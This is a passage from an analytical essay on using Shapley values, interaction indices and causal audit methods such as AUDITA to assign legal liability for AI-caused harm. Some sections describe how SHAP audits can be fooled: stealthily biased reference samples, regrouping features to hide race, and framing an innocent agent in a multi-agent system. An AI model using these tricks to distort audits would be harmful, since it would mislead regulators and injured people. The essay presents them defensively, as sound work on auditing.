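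Interventional and conditional values can differ even when they use the same data. Suppose A and B always print the same doses, which are wrong half the time, and a chatbot reads only A's document. Let x₁ be 1 if A's document is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for B's, so the output is f = x₁. In this case, both documents are wrong. The average output is 1/2 and the actual output is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between A and B.

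| Features kept | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A's document only | 1 | 1 |
| B's document only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A's document** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Shapley value of B's document** | **0** | **1/4** |

The two methods differ in the row where only B's document is fixed. Interventional values combine B's wrong document with A's documents from the whole collection, half of which are right. Conditional values combine it only with wrong documents from A, since A's document must be wrong when B's is. Conditional values therefore give B half the credit because its document reveals what A's says, even though the chatbot never read B's document.

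The interventional result is clearly better for establishing factual cause, but conditional values have another use. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and the two match perfectly. Interventional values give ethnicity no credit, while conditional values give it half. That could alert an investigator that the postcode is acting as a substitute for ethnicity, though it would not prove that the model used ethnicity.

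Conditional values also avoid combinations that never occur, such as a wrong dose from B beside a right one from A. But a realistic replacement can itself affect the output. Lu examined a language model's judgment that the review "plot is fun but confusing" was negative. When the last word was "brief" instead, replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the probability of a negative judgment from 0.03 to 0.51. That comparison makes "plot" seem to count against a negative judgment, but in the ranking Lu considers faithful, only "confusing" contributed more to the original judgment than "plot" did.

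Lu's solution is to prefer replacements that give the model no information about the answer. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, apply a similar idea to images, gradually altering the image until the model assigns nearly equal probability to every class. They add that a reference can instead express a particular contrast, such as one class against another. A court needs a particular contrast, such as with a dose checker that was switched on, because a checker that provides "no information" has no legal meaning.

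Some methods have a built-in baseline that nobody deliberately chose. For example, multiplying each input by its gradient is a one-step approximation of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for every input. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested methods with built-in baselines separately from those with a baseline chosen by the user. They used a small chaotic system with known equations, so they could calculate what each method should find. They concluded that the families of methods measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation.

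Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion from their survey of 105 works. They trace many disagreements to five choices: how to define a missing feature, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs to test, and how to pass scores back through a network. Their ten-item checklist asks researchers to report such choices. They also cite research in which switching between a baseline of zeros and an average baseline reversed the sign of most features' scores.

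In their view, dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. That is a sensible rule for research, but an expert in a lawsuit could follow it and still answer the wrong question, for instance by openly using a baseline in which the document was deleted when A's duty was to correct it.

Sarpong and Commey's protocol is more useful when two experts disagree. The experts first check that they measured the same output and divided the input into the same units. They then compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature, and measure how much of the difference comes from approximation. They should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

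### A credit refusal under Regulation B

American credit law is unusual because an official text describes acceptable baselines. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B puts into practice, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples of reasons applicants should learn.

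The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways for lenders that use a scoring system to select the reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

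Suppose a lender calculates a score by adding income in thousands of dollars to five times the years of credit history, and the pass mark is 74. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two years of history scores 40 + 10 = 50 and is refused.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average history | Points lost on income | Points lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $50,000 | 3 years | 10 | 5 | income |
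| Applicants at or just above the pass mark | $45,000 | 6 years | 5 | 20 | credit history |

Changing the reference group changes the main reason from income to credit history, although the applicant, the score and the decision stay the same. An interaction between the two factors can't explain the change, because the score adds them. For a score like this, the points lost are also the interventional Shapley values with the sign reversed. A lender who used SHAP with each group as the reference would therefore get the same two answers.

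An applicant with the average income and history of all applicants would score 65 and be refused too. Comparing a refused applicant with that average shows why they scored lower than usual, but not why they were refused. An applicant with the average income and history of those who just passed would score 75, so comparing against that average helps explain the refusal.

Even that comparison explains the score better than the decision. The applicant would score 70 with six years of history and the same income, or 55 with an income of $45,000 and the same history, and would be refused either way. Only both changes together would get them the loan, so neither factor is a but-for cause of the refusal. A Shapley calculation on the yes-or-no decision gives each factor half, even though history accounts for four times as many points as income.

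In this small example, the lender would probably list both reasons, and only their order would change. With twenty factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which ones appear at all. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids omitting a principal reason, but that rule is hard to enforce when two permitted methods can identify different ones.

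The commentary is stricter about which factors may appear in the reasons, allowing only those the system actually scored. This is a good reason not to use conditional values, which can give credit to a factor the model never used.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) contains the same wording on the two comparison groups. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, but the comment on selecting reasons remains in place. According to the summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly criticizes the new rule, lists the same three major changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

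European Union data protection law, by contrast, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The Court said that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

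In the loan example, such an explanation could be that the applicant would have passed with an income of $64,000 or with 6.8 years of credit history. It needs no average or reference group, and the applicant can check it against the pass mark. It is also close to a but-for test, since it describes what would have changed the decision. But someone still has to choose which changes to mention. An applicant might find it easier to earn more than to wait almost five years, and with twenty factors there would be many possible combinations.

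### Reference data chosen by chance or on purpose

A lender that compares each applicant with all past applicants may still get different reasons each time it runs SHAP, because for complicated models SHAP usually works from a small sample of the reference data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by explaining the same model's output for the same applicant five times, each time with 100 reference cases.

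In one example, a model confidently predicted a bad outcome for a loan applicant. One run of the attribution method gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. On a large credit dataset, a neural network's top reason differed between two runs in 42.9 percent of comparisons. A better way of choosing the reference sample reduced this to 32.0 percent. Results on two smaller datasets were much steadier, with the usual top reason staying first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. Hwang and colleagues caution that they could not control every source of randomness in the software, so the reference sample may not explain all the variation.

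Stable results can also be misleading. One common shortcut summarizes the reference data as a few typical cases, which changes the group each prediction is compared with. The reasons it gave varied much less from run to run. But on the same large dataset, its top three reasons for a decision tree's predictions differed substantially from those based on the full data in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for ordinary random samples.

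A company could also deliberately choose a sample that hides a reason. Suppose the lender doesn't want credit history to appear as a reason, and gives the auditor a sample of applicants that it calls random, with an average income of $55,000 and an average of two years of history. The sample's average score is 65, the same as for all applicants, so the auditor wouldn't notice anything wrong by checking the average score. But compared with this sample, the refused applicant loses 15 points on income and none on history.

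Laberge and colleagues showed a more sophisticated version of this in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023). They left the model unchanged and altered only which cases represented the reference data. In tests on real datasets, this reduced the score of a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, by up to 90 percent, and statistical checks of the sample failed to detect the bias. Auditors can prevent this by drawing the sample themselves from the complete records, or by using all the records if the calculation allows it. They should also choose the comparison group before seeing any scores, because a company allowed to choose it afterwards could openly pick the group that gives the scores it wants.

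Users are unlikely to notice a poorly chosen baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they replace a missing feature. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of these explanations or with none. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the participants more confident.

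The researchers also found that standard technical measures of an explanation's quality did not reliably predict how clear people found it or how useful it was for their decisions. These findings come from fraud analysts reviewing transactions and may not apply to jurors, who decide who caused an injury and would hear an opposing expert. Still, it would be risky to choose a baseline because its explanations seem clear or because people feel sure of their decisions after reading them.

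## How interactions between causes change the result

In one simpler version of the wrong-dose case, publisher B never covered the drug, so the injury required both A's document and D's switched-off checker. In another, the chatbot never had a dose checker, and either A's document or B's was enough to cause the injury. The Shapley value splits the $600,000 equally in both versions, even though A and D are both but-for causes in the first and neither A nor B is one in the second.

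A list of single scores therefore can't settle a but-for question. Someone who sees only "1/2 and 1/2" doesn't know whether removing one party would have saved the patient. What is missing is the *interaction*, the part of an effect that belongs to the parties together and to neither alone. For parties 1 and 2 it is

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅),

where ∅ is the set with nobody in it.

| | Both needed (A and D) | Each sufficient (A and B) |
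|---|---|---|
| Harm with neither party | 0 | 0 |
| Harm with only one of them | 0 | 1 |
| Harm with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| But-for causes | both | none |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

With two parties, the interaction term is the only information missing from the Shapley values. Adding half of it to a party's Shapley value gives the result of the removal test, and subtracting half gives the harm the party would have caused alone.

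The formula also works with probabilities. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose with probability 0.92 when it has both documents, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.01 with neither. The interaction is then 0.92 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.01 = −0.87, and the negative value shows that the documents largely duplicate each other's effect.

### The interaction index

In the full case, the interaction between two parties depends on the third. While the checker is on, A's and B's documents have no effect, so they don't interact. Once it is off, each can replace the other. The *Shapley interaction index* averages over these situations:

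I(i, j) = the sum, over every set T that leaves out i and j, of [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)],

where t is the number of parties in T. Thies and colleagues give a general formula that covers this index and a Banzhaf version, which differ only in their weights. With three parties the two are the same, because both give a weight of 1/2 to the third party's absence and 1/2 to its presence.

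| Pair | Interaction without the third party | Interaction with the third party | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| D and B | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

A positive index means that the causes produced the injury only in combination. D can't excuse itself by pointing to A's error, because the error was harmless until D switched off the checker. A negative index means that each cause was enough by itself, so each publisher can argue that the patient would have suffered the injury anyway. Section 27 of the Restatement exists to defeat that argument, which a lawyer can expect wherever the index is negative.

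The signs of the interaction index also distinguish two cases with identical Shapley values. On the overloaded bridge, the 6-unit weight has the same Shapley value as D, and the two 3-unit weights have the same values as A and B, but every interaction has the opposite sign. The index is −1/2 between the 6-unit weight and each 3-unit weight, and +1/2 between the two 3-unit weights.

But the index is also an average, so it can hide as much as a single score does. When Able and Baker push Paul's car, their interaction is +1 if Charlie isn't pushing and −1 if he is, so the index is zero. If three people had each separately done a third of the damage, their Shapley values would be the same as in this case, and the index would also be zero for every pair. An auditor should therefore report the interaction in each situation as well as the average.

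The index also depends on the baseline. If the auditor corrects the publishers' documents instead of deleting them, and the chatbot gives no dose when its sources conflict, neither A nor B produces the wrong dose without the other, and their index becomes +1/2. If the chatbot instead repeats the wrong dose with probability q when its sources conflict, the index is 1/2 − q.

### Counting parties differently

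Suppose A publishes through two imprints, and each carries the error. If the auditor lists the imprints as separate parties, the calculation includes three interchangeable documents instead of two. D completes the harm in every order except those in which it comes first, so its share rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Each document's share is 1/12. A's total share stays at 1/6, but B's falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and the difference goes to D.

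| Parties listed | D's total | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, B | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A as two imprints | $450,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| A as three imprints | $480,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| D as two subsidiaries | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The last row covers a case in which the checker has two off switches, either of which is enough to turn it off, and D's two subsidiaries each used one. D saves $100,000. Neither subsidiary is a but-for cause, because the other's switch would have kept the checker off. But each is a factual cause under section 27 of the Restatement, as A and B are.

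In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness in markets for training data. A seller can often increase its share by dividing its data among subsidiaries, which they call a *shell company attack*. They propose calculating a value for each data point and adding up the values for each owner. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms and keeps a group's value the same however the other groups are organized.

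That remedy is incomplete for liability. If the data points are documents, the second row of the table still applies, and A can shift costs from B to D by printing its error twice. Grouping by owner prevents this because it removes or restores both imprints together, which returns D's bill to $400,000.

Some statutes, such as the *South Carolina Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act*, allow a court to treat two or more persons as one party. The Act requires this when defendants acted in concert or when one is legally responsible for another's conduct. It doesn't require it for common ownership alone, so grouping D's subsidiaries would probably be at the judge's discretion. The decision can also affect who bears the risk of a bankruptcy. If two subsidiaries each have 30 percent of the fault, grouping them creates a single party with 60 percent, which is above the state's 50 percent threshold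 for joint and several liability.

South Dakota's provision, reproduced in LegalFix's *Determination of percentages of fault by trier of fact* (2019), permits grouping people whose acts are so interrelated that separating them would be unfair. A positive interaction index doesn't establish that acts are interrelated in this way. For example, A and D have an index of +1/2, though neither had any say in what the other did.

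Splitting a defendant into separate companies can also increase the total it pays. The General Court of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Pro rata shares of tortfeasors in entire liability; determination* sets the state's rule for claims between defendants. The rule ignores relative fault and can count a group as a single share "if equity requires". Dividing $600,000 into three equal shares makes each share $200,000. If A's two imprints are separate companies with separate shares, there are four shares of $150,000 and A's group pays $300,000.

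One drawback of grouping by owner is that it can clear a defendant because of who owns the other sources. Ferey and Dehez quote the law professor Michael Green on a worker who needs 100 units of asbestos exposure to develop cancer and receives 5 units from each of 21 defendants. Any 20 of them would have been enough, so all 21 are NESS causes with a share of 1/21 each. Green then asks whether it matters if one defendant supplied 100 units and another supplied 5. It does, because adding the smaller defendant no longer makes any insufficient set sufficient, which is also the reason behind Fischer's splitting argument. If one company owned 20 of the original 21 defendants, grouping would treat them as a single 100-unit source and clear the last one.

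One way to decide how to group causes is to look at the defendants' duties. If one proper check would have corrected both of A's imprints, A committed one breach and should count as one party. If 20 asbestos firms each breached a separate duty, they made 20 contributions, and a company that later buys them all should pay the sum. Grouping by owner is a sensible starting point because one owner has usually made one decision. The auditor should propose the list of parties before calculating any scores, and the court should be able to change it.

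This rule doesn't help with inputs to a model, because they have no owners. For language models, Sarpong and Commey list units ranging from fragments of words to whole documents. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied tables of personal data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, keeping the model fixed and changing only how they grouped an input's values. For one person in a census dataset, replacing exact age with 12 age bands moved age from the most important input to the fifth most important. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could make either change and describe it as routine data preparation.

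Later evidence makes the effect on rankings less certain. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that dividing numbers into bands materially changed the SHAP scores for a large majority of cases, but barely changed the rankings. Hwang and colleagues had found that when age ranked first before banding, it often fell three to five places. An average over all inputs can hide a large drop in one input's rank, so an auditor looking for age discrimination should test age itself, using the values the model received.

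### Causes that cancel each other

In the push-and-pull car example, a net force of 10 units is enough to destroy the car. A (5 units) and B (20) push against C (15). B or C alone would destroy the car, but the two together would leave it intact. Ferey and Dehez borrow the term "neutralizing causes" for such pairs. Without A, the interaction between B and C is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. When harm is yes-or-no, an interaction below −1 is possible only if some contribution prevents harm, so such a result is a useful warning sign.

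The equal Shapley shares of 1/3 arise partly because the harm table counts two different accidents as the same harm. With only A and C, the car would have gone the other way. If "harm" means only the fall that happened, A's share stays at 1/3, B's rises to 5/6 and C's becomes −1/6. Under this definition, A and B are both but-for causes. C's negative share correctly reflects that C was resisting the fall, but a court could not use it to set what C owes in damages.

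Under this narrower definition, A and C have an index of +1/2 even though, unlike D and A, they didn't depend on each other to cause harm. A's contribution mattered because it overcame C's, which worked against the harm. The legal reading of the signs is therefore reliable only when no contribution prevents harm.

Cancellation can also hide a real cause completely. Suppose one company's software orders double the correct dose of a drug, and another company's pump fails to deliver any. The double dose alone would have caused a loss of $400,000. Without the drug, the patient loses $200,000 whatever dose was ordered. The pump's failure therefore adds $200,000 to the loss if the order is correct and subtracts $200,000 if it is doubled, so its Shapley value, the average of the two effects, is zero. The software company owes the full $200,000 for an overdose the patient never received. An auditor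 who reports both effects along with the average will at least prompt someone to ask what the pump did.

### Finding interactions in large language models

A collection of twenty documents has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. As AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) explains, the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing them all soon becomes infeasible. Earlier methods managed about 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 with a method that works as follows:

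1. Run the model many times with different inputs masked, and record how each mask affects the output.
2. Assume that only a few interactions matter, and choose the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering garbled messages. Each important interaction then leaves a recognizable pattern in the results.
3. Decode the patterns into a formula that predicts the output for any mask, and calculate the scores from that formula.

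On long inputs, the formula predicted the models' outputs up to 20 percent better than single-score methods. For one question with 128 sentences of source material, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. The interaction gives an investigator a better lead, though one example doesn't prove the explanation.

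The main drawback is that the method needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts that number by a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large group of inputs interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so the researchers fitted trees to a sample of runs and extracted the interactions from them. *ProxySPEX* performs worse when the pattern is absent. For example, if two faults each cause harm alone but cancel completely when both are present, neither has any effect on average, and their effect shows up only when they are examined together.

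ProxySHAP (Thies et al., 2026) also starts with trees but calculates the interactions faster, then uses the sampled runs to correct the trees' errors. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction helps most with single scores and pairs, but it can make estimates for larger groups worse. The researchers recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

When the auditor has a causal model of the system, *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) offers an exact alternative that extends to interactions. The method skips redundant calculations. For example, once the auditor fixes the text that reaches the chatbot, changing the collection the text came from makes no difference, so that change needs no separate calculation.

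Heavy duplication remains difficult for methods that mask inputs at random. Suppose ten of 100 documents contain the same wrong dose, any one of them is enough to cause the error, and each run leaves out about half the collection. All ten will be missing in only about one run in 1,024, so 2,000 runs would include about two such cases, too few to fit a reliable model. The auditor should first search for copies, then remove them as a group.

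### When to report sets of causes

Whenever the parties interact, an audit should answer the question of factual cause by reporting the smallest sets of contributions that were sufficient for the harm. In the wrong-dose case, A and D together were enough for the injury, and so were B and D together. If no contribution prevents harm, these sets determine whether harm occurs under every combination of contributions. A but-for cause belongs to all of the sets, and a NESS cause belongs to at least one.

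A list of the smallest sufficient sets can become very long. If any 11 of 21 suppliers would have been enough, there are 352,716 such sets, and the auditor should state the rule "any 11 of 21" instead. If some contributions cancel others, the smallest sets no longer determine the table, so the report should include the relevant rows.

Single scores are enough when each party caused a separate part of the loss, because there is no joint part to divide. They can also help a court that has already decided which parties caused the loss and wants a starting point for their shares. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people find interactions harder to understand than single scores, which is a good reason to give a jury the sentence about A, B and D instead of a table of indices.

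## How the notions fare on failures of AI systems

Most research on failures of AI agents looks for a single culprit. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts read the logs and named the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it went wrong. The researchers then had language models do the same. At best, the models matched the experts on the agent in 53.5 percent of failures and on the step in only 14.2 percent.

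This collection, called Who&When, assigns blame to the earliest *decisive error*, an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test with a corrected action as the baseline, plus a tie-break. In the wrong-dose case with corrected documents as the baseline, A, B and D are all but-for causes, so the blame would go to whichever of them acted first. Tort law has no such tie-break, and an earlier wrong doesn't excuse a later one that was also necessary for the harm.

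The definition is also unclear about cases where either of two errors was enough to cause the failure. It allows the steps after the corrected one to change "to ensure correctness". If this means only that later agents respond to the correction, fixing one error leaves the other to cause the failure, so neither is decisive. If it also means that the later agents' own mistakes are fixed, the first agent to err is always blamed.

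The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those by discussion. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs and did not require them to agree. These three differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they began by writing code. The two disagree about the baseline, and no experiment on the system can settle what the agents should have done.

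In and colleagues blame the low scores of language models on benchmarks that accept only one answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because later methods score much higher on the same labels. For example, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how later steps used the output of earlier ones, and scores 72.3 percent for identifying the agent and 52.7 percent for identifying the step.

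On a newer collection, Who&When Pro, their method reaches 85.4 and 80.3 percent, but the cases are easier. With the same language model, reading the whole log once finds the right step in 69.7 percent of the newer cases, compared with 17.9 percent of the older ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made the newer collection by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The inserted error is therefore always a but-for cause, and the collection has no cases in which two errors were each enough to cause the failure.

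Other recent work has the same restriction. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) trains only on failures with a single error, and *CoLFA* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive mistake and holds whoever made it responsible. *POIROT* (2026) is an exception, since its task is to find the component or components where a fault began.

### How AUDITA separates cause from breach

*AUDITA*, by Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, makes no assumption that there is one culprit. It works as follows:

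1. *Signed record.* Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect each message should have. The system seals the record so that anyone can detect later changes.
2. *Production gate.* The program discards any command whose effect never reached the events that produced the harm. A document the chatbot never opened would drop out here.
3. *Graded cause.* The program applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to what remains and gives each agent a degree of responsibility. Two commands that were each enough get 1/2 each.
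4. *Replay.* The program reruns the system without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the harm disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.
5. *Duty and breach.* A separate check compares each agent's conduct with duties registered in advance. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was also a cause.

A failure to act can also be a cause, provided some agent had a duty to act. If a supervisor should have ordered a robot to stop and didn't, that failure gets a grade like any other contribution.

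Du and Chen first tested the method on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked in parallel, and an aggregator combined their answers under a declared rule. The researchers inserted faults and produced three sets of 480 cases. A solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures in the three sets. Du and Chen report a range of 95–98 percent, but 43 of 47 is 91 percent.

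These figures partly reflect the design of the system. Every answer passed through one aggregator, which would have prevented nearly all of the failures if it had done its duty. In 58.7 percent of cases in Who&When, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not blamed. Du and Chen identified those agents by their role names, so the figure doesn't show that each of them could have caught the error.

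They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot accidents. In its "redundancy" structure, two planners each give a command that is enough on its own to cause the accident. The "inert twin" has the same written record, but a lockout keeps the second command from having any effect. The table shows each method's error (lower is better).

| Method | Mathematics failures | Redundancy | Inert twin |
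|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.017 |
| Correcting one step at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUDITA | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A version of AUDITA that never sees the correct answers to the mathematics problems scored 0.159. The judge does well on the inert twin because only one planner is to blame there. A method that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict in both structures, so it is wrong in at least one.

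In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA blamed no one. The judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

### Why Shapley's error is partly a matter of definition

The correct answers in these tests are degrees of responsibility, limited to agents that breached a duty. The redundancy structure shows how much this matters. Its parties are the two planners, a dispatcher that passes on their commands and a robot that carries them out. The harm table is the same as in the version of the wrong-dose case that includes the language model's maker, so the Shapley values are 5/12 each for the dispatcher and the robot, and 1/12 for each planner.

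AUDITA's answer key gives each planner half and the other two nothing, because they only relayed or obeyed commands. Half the total difference between these shares and the Shapley shares is 10/12, or 0.833, which is the error in the table. The Shapley calculation was therefore correct, but it measured something different from the answer key.

A lawful-conduct baseline would remove the difference. The dispatcher and the robot did what their duties required, so replacing their conduct with lawful conduct changes nothing. Each planner then gets a Shapley value of 1/2, and the error is zero. The same baseline also brings the error on the inert twin to zero.

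Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares can still differ when everyone is at fault. In the wrong-dose case, degrees of responsibility scaled to add up to 1 are 1/2 for D and 1/4 for each publisher, while the Shapley shares are 2/3 for D and 1/6 for each publisher. Measured against the scaled degrees by the same formula, a perfect Shapley calculation would have an error of about 0.17, as large as AUDITA's error on the mathematics failures.

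On those failures, AUDITA without its duties had a higher error than the Shapley value, 0.408 against 0.223. With its duties, AUDITA did better than the Shapley value, but only by 0.05 to 0.06, and each method's results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 across the three sets. On the weakest language model tested, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 against 0.111. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same duties.

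AUDITA's perfect scores on CulpaBench show that the program correctly computes responsibility as it defines it. This is a useful check because Du and Chen calculated the answer key with separate code. But the key uses the same definition, so the scores don't show whether a court should use it.

The stronger argument for AUDITA is that a negligence court needs separate findings on breach and causation. When Du and Chen changed only the duty standard, the findings of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of incidents, although the causes stayed the same. A verdict is therefore of little use unless it states its duty standard.

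The separation also protects innocent agents from being framed. Suppose an attacker programs an agent to give a harmful order only if it receives a routine message from another agent. The harm would not occur without the message, so its sender is a but-for cause. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent agent always received the highest degree of responsibility, but AUDITA never found it culpable. An auditor who reported only a causal score would have helped the attacker frame the innocent agent.

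Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of the records contains a case of overdetermination, because whenever several failures contributed to an accident, all of them were necessary. Du and Chen therefore took the redundancy structure from legal and philosophical writing. The lack of such cases is some evidence that overdetermination, the hardest case for the but-for test, is rare in robot accidents, though 42 records are few and investigators may stop looking once they have found one sufficient cause. Overdetermination is more common in documents, as Yuan and colleagues' count of duplicated facts showed.

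### Liability between manufacturers and suppliers

A manufacturer and its suppliers can agree on the baseline in their contracts before anything goes wrong. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a formula for such contracts that uses each component's specification as its baseline. A cause is a smallest set of components such that the failure would not have happened if all of them had met their specifications.

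To find a component's share, the formula takes each such set that contains it and repairs everything in the set except that component. It then measures how far the system remains inside the failure zone. It averages these distances and scales the results to add up to 1.

In one of their examples, a car's emergency brake fails if the braking force reaches 250. The speedometer and the distance sensor both read too high, and the force is 326. Repairing only the speedometer lowers the force to 262, repairing only the sensor lowers it to 297.5, and repairing both lowers it to 239.5. Either fault alone is therefore enough to cause a failure. The speedometer's fault alone puts the force 47.5 over the limit and the sensor's alone puts it 12 over, so their suppliers pay about 80 and 20 percent respectively. Under a Shapley value based only on whether the brake failed, each supplier would pay half.

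The brake's controller also violated its specification, but repairing it isn't part of any smallest set of repairs that prevents the failure. Its supplier therefore pays nothing, just as a breach alone isn't enough for a negligence claim to succeed.

In the wrong-dose case, the smallest sets are D alone and A with B. If the injury counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the formula charges each party a third, or $200,000. Under the Shapley value, D would pay $400,000.

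To save computing time, Aryan and colleagues consider only sets up to a fixed size, and this limit can heavily affect the formula's result. They test limits of one, two and three. With a limit of one, D pays the full $600,000. If ten publishers had supplied the wrong dose, D would pay the full amount even with a limit of three, because preventing the injury without D would require correcting all ten documents. The researchers cite evidence that failures rarely involve more than three interacting components, but the number of copied documents could easily be higher.

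They compared their formula with the Shapley value on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 components, using 1,000 systems for each setting. The two methods usually agreed. With a limit of three, their shares differed by a total of more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 2, in at most 7.3 percent of runs. They call these percentages p-values and conclude that the methods do not differ significantly, but the percentages only measure how often the methods disagreed by a large amount. The wrong-dose case would count as a large disagreement, with a total difference of 0.67.

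The framework also departs from tort law in holding that no supplier owes anything when an outside event, such as extreme weather, would have caused the failure by itself. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a railway that had started a fire was still liable even if another fire, of innocent origin, would have done the same damage. Companies may agree to the framework's more lenient rule between themselves, but their contract can't take away an injured stranger's claim.

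### Errors in human–AI teams

When a person supervises an AI system, someone has to decide who is responsible for the mistakes the person never saw. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the AI and the designers of its referral rule responsible for all of these mistakes. They hold the person responsible only for wrong decisions on cases the AI referred.

In a chest X-ray test, only 2 of 158 errors were attributed to the stand-in for the doctor. Such a count could help a hospital improve its referral rule, but it would overstate the damages caused by missed referrals, since many of the errors would have happened anyway.

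Their other test replaced one of two essay graders with GPT-4. The combined grades scored 0.478 for agreement with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers call the remaining 0.522 the system's degree of blameworthiness. But the grades treated as correct came from the original human graders, so a team of humans could not have been wrong. Neither test shows how a real doctor or teacher behaves after seeing the AI's opinion.

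### Tracing a harmful answer to its prompt and documents

The wrong-dose case is the easiest type to audit. If the operator has kept the chatbot, an auditor can rerun it with everything that went into the answer, including the nurse's question, the documents, the operator's instructions and the dose checker.

*CARE* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customer-service agents in commercial use. Its replays change the model, the instructions and the tools separately where feasible. If the replays can't isolate one cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown". The procedure is meant to avoid retraining a model to work around a broken tool, but these labels would be just as sensible in a report to a court.

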